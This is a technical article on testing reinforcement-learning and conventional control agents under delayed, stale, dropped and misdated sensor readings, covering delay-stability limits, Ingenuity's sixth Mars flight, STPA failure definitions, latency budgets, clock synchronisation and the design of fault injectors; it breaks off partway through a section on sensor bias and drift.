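# Testing AI agents under delayed, stale and faulty sensor inputs before safety-critical use

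## Why late or stale inputs make a working agent fail

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Such agents drive cars, fly aircraft, adjust drug doses and run power or data networks. An agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In many recent systems, the policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Training usually uses a simulator where every observation is current, but in service, sensors freeze, networks delay messages and clocks fall out of sync. Testing under delayed, stale and faulty inputs means deliberately imposing these disturbances before release to find out how large each can get before the agent becomes unsafe.

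### Once round the loop

A car travelling at 30 m/s towards an obstacle might need 30 ms to expose and read out a camera image, 20 ms to send it to the computer, 100 ms for the policy to turn it into a braking command, and 50 ms for the brakes to engage. When the car starts to slow, it is responding to an image that is 200 ms old. The car has moved 6 m since the exposure, and the loop starts again on a changed scene.

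Most of the vocabulary of the subject names something that can go wrong on this circuit.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | The time one stage of the loop takes | The policy needs 100 ms to compute a command |
| Jitter | Variation in latency from one step to the next | Transport takes 20 ms on most steps and 90 ms on a few |
| Observation age | The time between the moment of measurement and the moment an action based on it takes effect | The brakes respond to an image 200 ms old |
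| Stale value | An old measurement presented as if it were current | A frozen sensor keeps reporting 30 m/s while the car brakes |
| Timestamp error | The gap between the time attached to a measurement and the true time of measurement | A radar's clock runs 50 ms ahead, so each reading looks 50 ms fresher than it is |
| Dropout | A measurement that never arrives | A glucose monitor loses its radio link for ten minutes |
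| Sensor drift | A slowly growing error in the sensor's own readings | A pressure gauge reads a little higher each week at the same pressure |

In *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) write the total delay as the sum of sensing, inference and execution delays, and note that only the total matters for choosing the action. A tester still has to know where a delay occurs to reproduce it, and *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for stress-testing learned policies, imposes observation delay, action delay and a varying control period as separate disturbances. When delays vary at random, which is called jitter, observations can arrive in a bunch or in the wrong order, and an agent that treats the latest arrival as the latest measurement will sometimes replace newer data with older data.

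### How a late reading differs from a noisy one

Late readings were correct when the sensor took them. They lie in the normal range and vary smoothly, so they pass any check that looks only at their values. The error in a late reading is roughly the speed at which the quantity changes multiplied by the reading's age. At 30 m/s, a reading that is 0.2 s old is off by about 6 m; at 10 m/s, it is off by about 2 m. Averaging several readings usually reduces random noise, which scatters them around the true value, but it does not remove the error caused by delay.

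This error keeps the same sign for as long as the motion continues, so averaging can't remove it and actually makes it worse. The mean of five readings taken 0.1 s apart is, in effect, 0.2 s older than the newest reading, which adds another 6 m of error at 30 m/s. When a car is closing on a stopped lorry, the error always makes the gap look larger than it is, because the data date from when the car was farther away.

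Delays do harm because the world changes between the observation and the action; if nothing changes, a delay is harmless (*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, 2025). *HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this from simulated robot arms, controlled by policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The camera was in the wrong place, and software converted its images back to the view used in training. The simulator normally pauses while the software computes, so computation adds no delay. When the arm instead held its pose for 0.25 s at each decision, task success changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 percentage points. Little in the scene could change during the delay because the arm was at rest.

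Software can correct much of the error in a late reading if it has the reading's true age. For example, if a gap was 50 m when measured 0.2 s ago and the closing speed is 30 m/s, the best estimate of the present gap is 44 m. If a frozen sensor sends an old value with a fresh timestamp, the value looks current and the software doesn't correct it. A wrong timestamp makes the software correct by the wrong amount. Timestamp errors and stale values should therefore have their own tests.

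### How much delay a simple loop tolerates

So far the age of a reading has only produced a wrong number. In a feedback loop the wrong number produces an action, the action changes the next reading, and the errors can feed on themselves. The smallest example has one quantity to correct. Let x be a drone's distance from the point where it should hover, and let a controller move it back at a speed proportional to the error, using a measurement τ seconds old:

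dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

The rate k sets how strongly the controller corrects an error. At k = 5 per second, an error of 1 m produces a speed of 5 m/s towards the target. If there is no delay, the error decays smoothly to zero for any positive k.

If the drone starts 1 m from the target and τ = 0.2 s, every measurement that reaches the controller in the first 0.2 s still reads 1 m. The drone therefore flies at the full 5 m/s and reaches the target at 0.2 s. But the measurement arriving then was taken at the start of the approach, so the drone keeps going, and at 0.4 s it is half a metre past the target.

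In this case the swings shrink and the drone settles, an outcome that depends only on the product kτ. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) describes how the error behaves in an equation scaled so that k = 1, so the delay there equals kτ here. Up to kτ = 1/e (about 0.37), the error shrinks without overshoot. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), it overshoots and the swings die out. At π/2 steady swings can persist, and above π/2 they grow without limit. With k = 5 per second, overshoot therefore begins at an age of about 0.074 s and instability at 0.314 s.

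Both limits come from substituting a trial solution into the equation. At the edge of stability, the error swings steadily as x = cos(ωt), so its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt). This equals the other side of the equation, −k cos(ωt − ωτ), when ω = k and ωτ = π/2, which gives kτ = π/2. The measurement is then a quarter of a cycle late, so the controller pushes hardest as the drone passes through the target. For a smooth return, substituting x = e^(−λt) gives k = λe^(−λτ). The right-hand side is at most 1/(eτ), so a smooth return exists only while kτ ≤ 1/e.

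Doubling k makes the loop correct errors more quickly but halves the input age it can tolerate, so a controller tuned for a sharp response in a delay-free simulator will tolerate less delay later. In the smooth regime, λ is larger than k, so a small delay makes the loop settle faster. A test that scored only settling time would therefore show an improvement while the loop's tolerance for further delay was shrinking.

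Stability depends on how a reading's age changes over time as well as how large it gets. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a non-delay term* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2016) gives the same π/2 limit and also treats a loop that refreshes its measurement at fixed intervals and holds the value in between. Each interval of length h multiplies the error by 1 − kh, so the loop is stable while kh stays below 2. For k = 5, the hold must therefore be shorter than 0.4 s. This loop remains stable if the reading's age repeatedly climbs from zero to 0.35 s and resets, but not if the age is constant at 0.35 s.

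### Ingenuity's sixth flight

A loop's stability margin is how much extra delay, or extra strength of correction, it can absorb before it goes unstable. In the example above, with k = 5 and inputs that are usually 0.1 s old, the margin is 0.214 s of extra delay. On 22 May 2021, such a margin kept NASA's Ingenuity helicopter in the air over Mars.

NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, describes the Ingenuity helicopter's sixth flight. Ingenuity was to climb to 10 m, fly 150 m southwest at 4 m/s, and then fly two shorter legs. The onboard software estimated position, velocity and attitude from accelerations and rotation rates measured by an inertial unit, and the control system used these estimates to adjust the flight controls 500 times a second. Such estimates drift, so a downward-looking camera took 30 pictures a second to correct them. The navigation algorithm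 used each picture's timestamp to predict where known ground features should appear, then corrected the estimates using the difference between their predicted and actual positions in the picture.

About 54 seconds into the flight, one picture went missing. At 30 pictures a second, the loss itself hardly mattered, but every later picture had an inaccurate timestamp. The algorithm therefore compared each picture with a prediction for the wrong moment and kept correcting for what Grip calls "phantom errors". The helicopter began to tilt back and forth, at times by more than 20 degrees, with large control inputs and spikes in power use. It oscillated for most of the remaining flight.

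NASA does not give the size of the timing error. If it was one frame, a thirtieth of a second, then at 4 m/s the ground features would have been about 13 cm from their predicted places, a small error for a craft 10 m up. But the error depends on how the craft is moving, and each corrective tilt changed that motion.

The helicopter's designers had planned for late data. *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, written by Grip, Lam and colleagues before the mission, explains that latency in the control loop had to be minimal because the craft is unstable without active control and its dynamics are fast. Estimates from the navigation computer reached the flight computer several milliseconds late, so the flight computer used stored inertial data to bring them up to date and to bridge short gaps. If 50 consecutive packets, a tenth of a second of data, failed to arrive, it would start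 an emergency landing. These measures don't protect against an image that arrives roughly on schedule with the wrong timestamp. The team also simulated 247 flights with randomly varied conditions, including latencies, but the published list of what they varied, which may be incomplete, contains no timestamp errors.

Grip credits the safe landing, about 5 m from the intended spot, largely to the team's having designed the control system to stay stable despite significant errors, including timing errors. The software also stops using the camera in the last phase of the descent, and once it did so the oscillation stopped and the helicopter levelled out. The rotors, actuators and power system had enough in reserve to meet the extra demand. A month later, the team reported in NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* that capturing large colour images loaded the processor heavily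 and may have made it drop navigation pictures. Flights 7 and 8 went without colour images, and the team prepared an update to detect and correct timestamp errors.

Ingenuity used conventional autonomy, not a learned policy. Its software combined control laws designed by classical methods and an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for merging sensor readings with a model of motion. Because the control laws were explicit, the engineers could compute margins for them, and did so across many randomly altered models of the helicopter.

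### Why a learned policy comes without a limit

A neural network has no single k, because it may react strongly to a small change in one situation and hardly at all in another. An engineer can differentiate the network at one operating point to get a local value, but that value is little help in predicting behaviour far from that point, where a delayed loop tends to end up once it starts to oscillate.

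Intuition is a poor guide to stability, even with one variable. Berezansky and Braverman take their stable hold-and-refresh loop, with kh = 1.8, and add a second correction that has no delay and only pushes the error towards zero. It acts for about the first quarter of each interval and then switches off. The combined loop is unstable, and its error grows by about a third per interval. A neural network can switch its response on and off in far more complicated ways.

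Mathematical guarantees exist for a narrow class of systems. *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025) derives a condition under which a loop containing a feedforward network is stable near its operating point for a constant delay of any length. The method needs a linear system that is "positive", meaning that quantities which start at or above zero stay there. This requires the coefficient of every delayed term, including the network's contribution, to be zero or more. The hovering drone fails this requirement because it corrects by subtracting an old error and can overshoot through zero. The more general methods the paper compares it with scale poorly with network size, and engineers must rerun them whenever the assumed delay changes. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists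 stability certification as an open challenge.

Delay also interferes with how these policies learn. Standard reinforcement learning relies on the Markov property, which means that the current observation and action contain all the information that affects what happens next. Delayed observations break this property. A measured gap of 50 m can correspond to a true gap of 50, 47 or 44 m depending on the measurement's age, and a policy that receives only the measurement cannot distinguish these cases. Lee and colleagues explain that the property can in principle be restored by combining the last available observation with all the actions taken since then. However, the set of possible inputs then grows exponentially with the length of the delay, which makes learning slow.

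An agent that ignores delays in its observations can perform very badly. On simulated body-control tasks with random delays of up to 5, 10 or 20 steps, Lee and colleagues found that a standard algorithm without memory did about as well as a policy acting at random. Their version of the algorithm did nothing on steps without a usable new observation, so some of the poor performance may come from inaction rather than old data.

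Training with delays helps, though how much depends on the agent's design. The agents in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) trained on delays of 0 to 20 steps and were then tested on delays of 10 to 20. One that only stacked recent observations as input got sharply worse, even though it had trained on the full range of delays in the test. A variant whose world model accounted for the delays remained stable. The training range and type of algorithm are not enough to predict how much delay a particular agent will tolerate, so testers have to measure it.

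Those measurements define an operating envelope, the written set of conditions within which the agent may run. In driving, this is usually called the operational design domain (ODD). Ingenuity's designers used a similar envelope for weather and terrain, with an air density of 0.014 to 0.02 kg/m³, horizontal wind of at most 9 m/s and a landing slope of at most about 10 degrees. An envelope for timing might likewise allow observations up to 150 ms old and no more than three missing images in a row, at speeds up to 20 m/s. The speed limit belongs in the same entry as the age limit because a vehicle travels 3 m in 150 ms at 20 m/s, but 4.5 m at 30 m/s.

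## Defining failure and measuring normal timing

Mistakes made before any fault is injected can make an envelope entry such as "observations up to 150 ms old" wrong. The tester may have chosen the wrong failure criteria, so that a drone passed despite flying too close to trees. Or the tester may have misjudged the delay already present in the undisturbed loop. If the loop normally acts on data 140 ms old and a test adds 50 ms, the agent is acting on data 190 ms old, so a limit of "50 ms" means little unless the 140 ms baseline is also reported.

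### What counts as failure

The training reward is a poor measure of failure because it usually mixes safety with speed, comfort and energy use. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) separates hard objectives, which a system must always meet, from soft ones, which it may trade off. In its driving example, staying in lane and keeping a safe gap are hard objectives, while smoothness and energy use are soft.

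System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out the hard objectives. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) start from the observation that accidents can happen when no component has failed. Sensors in the Mars Polar Lander's legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded, as such sensors normally do. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 m above the surface. Late data can cause the same kind of accident even when every sensor and message meets its specification.

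The analysis begins with losses, meaning anything the people involved refuse to accept, such as a death or a wrecked aircraft. It then lists hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. For example, an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground is a hazard, while brake failure is only a possible cause of it. A constraint states what must hold to prevent the hazard, in this case a minimum distance that the aircraft must keep from those objects.

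Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of which controller commands what and which feedback it receives, and goes through the commands one at a time. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller doesn't give it when the situation requires it;
- the controller gives it when it does harm;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

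Each unsafe control action must include its context, because braking is correct after landing but dangerous during take-off. In the handbook's main example, an automatic braking controller on an airliner brakes "too late (>TBD seconds) after touchdown". The time limit is still to be determined (TBD), and a delay test needs it to decide whether the controller passes.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. The controller may brake late because its processing is slow, or because a filter delays the wheel-speed signal, so the controller still treats the aircraft as airborne. It may also send the command on time to an actuator that responds slowly. Each scenario shows where in the loop a tester can insert a delay. Thomas (2025) has since proposed a more formal structure for scenarios in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly so that reviewers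 can find gaps.

One way to fill in the TBD is to increase the command delay until something goes wrong. *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023), a study of slow responses in self-driving software, did this for a car when the vehicle 10 m ahead brakes suddenly. The car crashed once the delay passed about 620 ms at 20 km/h, or 410 ms at 35 km/h. When an obstacle emerged from behind parked vehicles 3.9 m ahead, at 25 km/h, the limit was about 160 ms. A delay limit therefore needs to specify the speed and distance at which it applies. These figures mark the point of collision, which is the loss. A pass mark based on the hazard, which is too small a gap, would be stricter.

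### RL-STPA and the delivery drone

A neural network has no separate braking or steering module to show in a control diagram, so *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) divides the mission instead of the controller. Its example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest, using a policy trained by reinforcement learning for 20 million steps. The paper splits the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing, and reports results for obstacle avoidance.

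For the drone, the losses are injury, property damage, damage to the drone itself and a failed mission. The hazards are passing too close to an obstacle, not reaching the target, and not recovering from an excessive manoeuvre. The drone must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and fly no faster than 15 m/s. One of the unsafe control actions is acting to avoid an obstacle too late to clear it safely.

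The team then had the drone fly round a tree in increasing wind:

| Wind (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The team ran 20 episodes for the baseline and for each of the other scenarios whose flight paths it plotted. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 episodes per wind level. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of episodes. The team attributed the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. It concluded that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 m/s.

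That conclusion is too favorable. If each level had 20 episodes, the drone failed once in 20 at the stated limit, and 20 episodes are weak evidence for a safety claim. More seriously, the drone broke the 0.25 m separation rule even in the baseline, with one tree and no wind, where its success rate was 100%. The team lists this as a hazard but didn't count it as a failure when calculating the success rate. An episode should count as a failure if the drone doesn't complete its task or enters a hazardous state, whether or not it hits anything. The team added a penalty for flying too close and further training in wind, but left the results to future work.

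The published results cover wind and obstacles but not delays, although the method's test menu includes sensor delays of 0 to 5 frames, actuator lags of 0 to 5 time steps, sensor noise and a partly blocked view. The wind results can't be used to predict the effects of those delays, so the 4.5 m/s limit applies only to a drone with the same timing as in the simulator. A delay in frames also has to be converted into time. At 30 frames a second, five frames last 167 ms, during which a drone at its top speed of 15 m/s travels 2.5 m, ten times the separation it must keep.

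### A latency budget

The second step is to establish how old the agent's observations are when nothing is wrong. A latency budget does this by adding up the delays at each stage. The illustrative figures below are for a vehicle whose camera takes a picture every 33 ms and whose policy starts a new step every 100 ms, using the newest picture available.

| Stage | Time taken | Age of the picture at the end |
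|---|---|---|
| Picture waits for the next step to start | up to 33 ms | 33 ms |
| Transport to the computer | 10 ms | 43 ms |
| Computing the action | 60 ms | 103 ms |
| Actuation | 40 ms | 143 ms |
| Vehicle holds the action until the next one replaces it | 100 ms | 243 ms |

The action takes effect when the picture is up to 143 ms old, and the vehicle keeps applying it for another 100 ms. By then the picture is up to 243 ms old, and at 20 m/s the vehicle has travelled up to 4.9 m since the exposure. The longest delay before a response is also 243 ms, because an obstacle that appears just after the exposure is only captured in a later picture, and the next step may start just before that picture is available.

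Published latencies often leave out part of the total delay. Liu and colleagues point out that "end-to-end latency" in driving research usually covers only computation and omits the wait for a sensor frame. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports delays from perception to decision on a full-scale vehicle, excluding actuation. Before comparing two latencies, a tester has to check where each measurement starts and stops.

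Some stages take nearly the same time on every step and others vary. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), which studies cars that send their computing to remote servers, divides the loop from capture to actuation into nine terms and treats communication and competition for the graphics processor as the random ones. Measuring a random term requires a long log, while a few measurements are enough for a fixed one.

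### Recording age when the action takes effect

The most reliable way to measure observation age is to attach the capture time to each observation and keep it there. Every stage logs when it receives the data and when it passes them on. When the action takes effect, the logger subtracts the capture time from the current time, and repeats this until the next action takes over. Many robots run on the ROS 2 software framework, and the ros2_tracing tool can record these events with little slowdown. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends the tool but warns that its recordings take a long time to convert, which slows debugging.

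In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show how much delay a test can miss if it measures only computing time. They ran public driving models on a full-size electric van and required each plan to be ready within 1.2 s of its newest picture. One model, DriveVA, typically took 1.50 s in total, and none of its plans met the deadline, although computing a plan took only 1.03 s. Preparing the picture took another 0.12 s, and decoding, further processing and publishing took 0.34 s. The picture behind the plan in use was typically 2.26 s old, because a new plan arrived only every 1.5 s and the van followed the old one until then. As in the budget above, the picture's age of 1.5 s on arrival plus, on average, half of the 1.5 s hold gives 2.25 s.

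Another model, LTF, needed only 0.06 s to compute a plan, but by the time it finished, the oldest of the three camera images it used was typically 0.77 s old. Most of that time was spent waiting for the last image to arrive. When an agent has several inputs, the age of each one therefore needs to be measured.

Timing the system from outside the loop is a useful check on the logs. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, made a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car and timed the car's reaction, over 500 runs. This method catches delays that nobody thought to log, but only those the simulator contains. Their simulator supplied object detections directly, so the team had to allow extra time for sensors and detection in the real car.

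### Percentiles and bursts

Mean latency doesn't show how slow the slowest steps are, and those steps matter most. The driving software that Liu and colleagues set out to improve had an average latency of 74 ms and a worst case of 203 ms. Dehler and colleagues used the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of measurements stay below. It was 319 ms with all computing on board and 450 ms when a remote server planned the car's trajectory. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), an industry benchmark, uses the 99.9th percentile for its safety-critical tasks. Higher percentiles require longer logs. At ten steps a second, a system exceeds its 99.9th percentile about once every 100 seconds, so collecting even ten examples takes around 17 minutes.

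Percentiles don't show whether late steps cluster. Dehler and colleagues argue that the 99th percentile is enough for their evaluation because a system running at 10 Hz exceeds it only once every ten seconds on average, and the next cycle, 0.1 s later, will very likely be on time. That holds if late steps are independent, but there is good reason to doubt that they are. Liu and colleagues found that latency rises with the number of vehicles nearby and that heavy computation comes in bursts, so the cause of one late step will often still be present at the next.

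The timing record should give the longest run of late steps and what was happening at the time, as well as the mean and the high percentiles. Two logs of 1,000 steps, each with ten late steps, can have identical means and percentiles even if the late steps are scattered in one log and consecutive in the other. The agent recovers after each scattered late step, but ten in a row at 10 Hz keep it on old data for a full second.

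### Clocks that disagree

Subtracting a reading's capture time from the current time gives its correct age only if both times come from synchronised clocks. Even a small offset between the clocks matters when the robot turns quickly. *Boxi* (2025), on the design of a robot sensor unit, calculates that a timestamp error of 1 ms shifts a point 25 m away by about 8.7 cm if the robot is turning at 200 degrees a second.

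Computers can estimate the gap between their clocks by exchanging messages. Suppose A sends a message at 0 ms on its own clock and B receives it at 55 ms on B's clock. B replies at 60 ms, and A receives the reply at 15 ms on A's clock. The outward trip seems to take 55 ms and the return trip −45 ms. If both trips really take the same time, each lasts 5 ms and B's clock is 50 ms ahead. But if the outward trip takes 9 ms and the return trip 1 ms, the true gap is 46 ms, so the estimate is wrong by 4 ms. The clocks also run at slightly different rates, which changes the gap over time, so the computers have to keep exchanging messages. *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026), on cars that share sensor data, tracks both the gap and the drift with exchanges based on the Precision Time Protocol, a standard for synchronising devices over a network.

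Sensors need to be synchronised with the main computer as well as with one another. *Simultaneous Triggering and Synchronization of Sensors and Onboard Computers* (Nissov, Khedekar and Alexis, 2025) criticises earlier designs that left the main computer on its own clock. A robot built that way can align its pictures and laser scans perfectly and still be unable to tell how old they are when it acts.

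### Timestamps applied on arrival

A timestamp should record when the sensor took the measurement. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a radar takes a measurement at 1.000 s and the data arrive at 1.030 s. If the software stamps the data on arrival, the log omits the 30 ms delay and the agent treats the reading as current. The software can subtract the delay if it is constant, as it may be in a camera's image processing, but no fixed correction works for a delay that varies. *i2Nav-Robot* (2025), a set of robot navigation recordings, gives this as its main objection to stamping data on receipt.

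The same robot can produce both good and bad timestamps. In *GrandTour* (2026), a collection of recordings from a walking robot, one camera system stamps each picture at the middle of its exposure, but a second camera, connected by USB, provides only unreliable times. *FoMo* (2026), another set of robot recordings, used a camera whose driver software added the timestamp at some unknown time after the shutter. *FoMo* measured this delay by filming a display of changing barcodes, each encoding the current time, and comparing the time in the picture with the driver's timestamp. The method needs no access to the camera's internals, but the result also includes the display's own delay.

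### Logs from an idle machine

Huang and colleagues timed five models on a laboratory computer and on the van, which had an identical graphics processor. The table gives the median computing time in milliseconds.

| Model | Laboratory | Van, model alone | Van, all software running | Van, display tools closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 947 | 947 | 1,133 | 976 |
| ReCogDrive | 513 | 627 | 1,334 | 741 |
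| DriveVLA-W0 | 485 | 509 | 980 | 598 |
| WAM-Flow | 781 | 900 | 2,657 | 1,207 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 959 | 1,337 | 4,531 | 2,014 |

All five met the 1.2 s deadline in the laboratory. With the van's standard software running, three missed it, and WAM-Flow took more than three times as long as in the laboratory. Most of the slowdown came from three programs that only displayed information to the people on board. A timing log is therefore valid only for the software configuration in which it was recorded, and opening a diagnostic window during a test can change the timing being measured.

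Delay also depends on processor settings and message rates. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes experiments in which variable processor speeds lengthened delays, and others in which delays shrank as messages became more frequent. A test that sends data more slowly than the real sensors can therefore overstate the delay, and a drive on an empty road will probably understate it. The log has to come from the release hardware and software, with sensors at their normal rates and in the busiest conditions the envelope is meant to allow.

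## Building a test loop that injects delays and sensor faults

A log of normal timing shows how old the agent's data usually are. To test the agent with older or faulty data, the tester needs an injector, which is software or hardware that alters data as they pass through the loop. It can sit between the sensors and the agent, between the agent and the actuators, or in both places. In each test, the injector imposes a stress condition, which is a disturbance with a specified place in the loop, type, size, schedule and random seed. *RobustRLlib* keeps nearly the same record for each of its conditions and adds a rule for whether to redraw random values at every step, once per episode (a complete run from start to finish or failure), or never.

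The injector can be a separate program on robots that use ROS, where programs exchange messages on named channels. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), a paper on a racing car's software, renames the channels so that every message reaches the injector first. The injector republishes each message under the original name, unchanged unless the tester has configured a fault, so the other programs need no changes. *ROS Help Desk* (2025), a tool for diagnosing robot errors, uses the same arrangement. Its configuration file specifies the sensor and the fault's type (corrupted, dropped or delayed data), size and frequency.

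The examples below use a car closing on a stopped lorry at 20 m/s, with one step every 50 ms, so the gap shrinks by 1 m per step. In the formulas, y(t) is the reading the sensor takes at time t, and o(t) is what the agent receives at time t.

### Late readings

The simplest fault is a fixed delay d:

o(t) = y(t − d)

If the gap shrinks by 1 m per step, an agent with a four-step delay receives a reading of 44 m when the true gap is 40 m. To create this delay, the injector only has to store recent readings. The physics simulator MuJoCo has had built-in delays for both sensors and actuators since version 3.5.0, released in February 2026.

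Real delays seldom last a whole number of steps. RobustRLlib therefore stores each observation with a timestamp and estimates the delayed observation by interpolating linearly between the stored entries just before and after the required time. Its simulated hopping robot has a control step of 8 ms, and the shortest observation delays in its tests are 2 to 4 ms. A whole-step buffer would have to round these to 0 or 8 ms.

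But interpolation can produce values that no sensor would send. It gives 0.5 halfway between "no contact" (0) and "contact" (1), and 180° halfway between compass headings of 359° and 1°, which is the opposite direction. It also averages out noise. A value halfway between two readings with independent noise has half the noise variance of either one, so the delayed sensor looks less noisy than the original.

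Interpolation can give the agent information too early. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every 8 ms and the link takes 4 ms to deliver it. At 16 ms, interpolation averages the readings from 8 ms and 16 ms, although the second wouldn't arrive until 20 ms. The real agent would still be using the reading from 8 ms. To imitate a slow link with delay d, the injector should deliver the newest reading that is at least d old. Interpolation better suits a sensor that measures a smooth quantity a few milliseconds before each step, when the simulator has stored no value.

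The injector also needs a rule for the start of an episode, when no reading is old enough to deliver. RobustRLlib returns the episode's first observation. Gymnasium, a common library of training environments, has a delay function that returns zeros until the delay has elapsed, according to the Farama Foundation's *Observation Wrappers*. A gap reading of zero means that the car has already hit the lorry, so any emergency braking that follows is an artefact of the injector.

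### Readings out of order

When the delay varies from one reading to the next, the injector needs a queue:

```
at each step t:
    draw a delay d, in whole steps
    queue y(t) with capture time t and arrival time t + d
    deliver every queued reading whose arrival time is t
```

Lee and colleagues give an example in which the readings from steps 1, 2 and 3 are late by two, three and one steps, so they arrive at steps 3, 5 and 4. If the gap starts at 50 m and shrinks by 1 m per step, these readings are 49, 48 and 47 m. Software that always uses the latest arrival would use 49, then 47, then 48 m. At step 5 the gap would seem to have grown by a metre, while the true gap is 45 m. Software that compares capture times would ignore the 48 m reading because it is older than the 47 m one.

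Lee and colleagues' agent holds every reading until the longest possible delay has passed. This puts the readings back in order, but the agent always acts on data as old as that delay. The injector should deliver readings as they arrive and leave any sorting to the release software, whatever rule it uses, because the test has to cover the sorting too.

RobustRLlib can draw its delays at random, but its lookup returns exactly one observation per step, so the agent never has a step with no new reading or with several. Testing those cases requires the queue.

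### Frozen, missing and misdated readings

A frozen sensor repeats one reading for L steps:

o(t) = y(t₀) for t₀ ≤ t < t₀ + L

Under a fixed delay the car's error stays at 4 m, but under a freeze it grows by 1 m per step. Ten steps after the reading freezes at 40 m, the true gap is 30 m. The injector should offer two versions of the freeze, one that repeats the old timestamp and one that attaches a fresh timestamp each time, because a simple age check catches only the first.

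A dropout removes the reading altogether:

o(t) = y(t) with probability 1 − p, otherwise nothing

When a reading is dropped, the software may reuse the last one, insert a zero or set a flag, and the test should do whatever the release version does. Dropping each reading independently makes long gaps far too rare. At ten readings a second and a drop probability of p = 0.1, ten losses in a row would occur about once in 30 years of continuous driving, but a radio link that fails for one second loses ten readings each time. The injector therefore needs to be able to drop readings in bursts.

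Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, provide an open toolkit that injects 94 kinds of fault into camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data. The toolkit labels each frame with the category of fault, the affected part of the sensor and the severity, so a tester can check whether a fault detector fired on the right frames. They demonstrate the toolkit on recorded drives, which are enough for testing perception or fault detection. But a recorded scene doesn't change when the car brakes, so testing the whole loop requires a simulator or a real vehicle.

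A timestamp fault leaves the reading alone and shifts its recorded time by ε:

recorded time = capture time + ε

Suppose the true gap is 40 m and the agent receives a reading of 44 m that is 200 ms old. Software that corrects for age should subtract 4 m, but if the timestamp error ε is +100 ms, it subtracts only 2 m and gets 42 m. The injector would imitate the fault on Ingenuity's sixth flight by dropping one image and shifting the timestamp of every later one.

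A timestamp fault can become a different fault before it reaches the agent. In *FaultGene* (2026), which tests driving software, the perception model can handle out-of-order readings only up to a limit, and the test set-up treats anything later as a dropped frame. A test labelled "timestamp error of 300 ms" may therefore actually test dropout, so the log should record both what the injector sent and what reached the agent.

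### Late commands and uneven steps

On the output side, a delay of n steps means that the actuator carries out an old command:

executed command at step t = a(t − n)

RobustRLlib implements this with a buffer that delays commands by a whole number of steps, and it fills the first n steps with the agent's first command. The shortest command delay it can impose on the hopping robot is therefore one step, or 8 ms, although its observation delays can be shorter. Testers who need finer control can put the buffer in the physics simulation, which updates the robot every 2 ms.

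The length of the step itself can also vary. RobustRLlib adds a random extra time ξ to the normal control period and holds the command for the resulting number of physics updates:

number of updates = round((normal period + ξ) / update length)

If the normal period is 8 ms and the extension ξ is 6 ms, the robot holds its command for seven 2 ms updates. RobustRLlib draws ξ from an exponential distribution, so many extensions are short, but about 5% exceed three times the mean. In a task where a simulated arm pushes an object, the mean varies between episodes, from 2.5 to 20 ms.

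An exponential distribution is convenient because it has only one parameter, but it can only lengthen a step. Each draw is independent of the last, so long steps don't cluster within an episode as they do when a computer is overloaded. If the tester has a timing log from the release system, replaying stretches of it with the steps in order preserves these clusters.

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) distinguishes late commands from infrequent ones. Its test suite simulates latency by executing the command from n steps earlier, and limited throughput by repeating each command for k steps.

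### Misaligned and drifting sensors

Sensors can disagree about time or about position. For time, the injector gives each sensor its own delay:

o(t) = (y₁(t − d₁), y₂(t − d₂))

To inject a position fault, the test loop rotates and shifts one sensor's measurements relative to the others, or changes the calibration data that describe where the sensor sits. FaultGene takes the second approach. An error of 1° in a sensor's direction shifts the measured position of an object 50 m away by about 0.9 m.

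A bias adds a constant b to every reading, and a drift adds an error that grows at a rate r:

o(t) = y(t) + b

o(t) = y(t) + r · (t − t₀)

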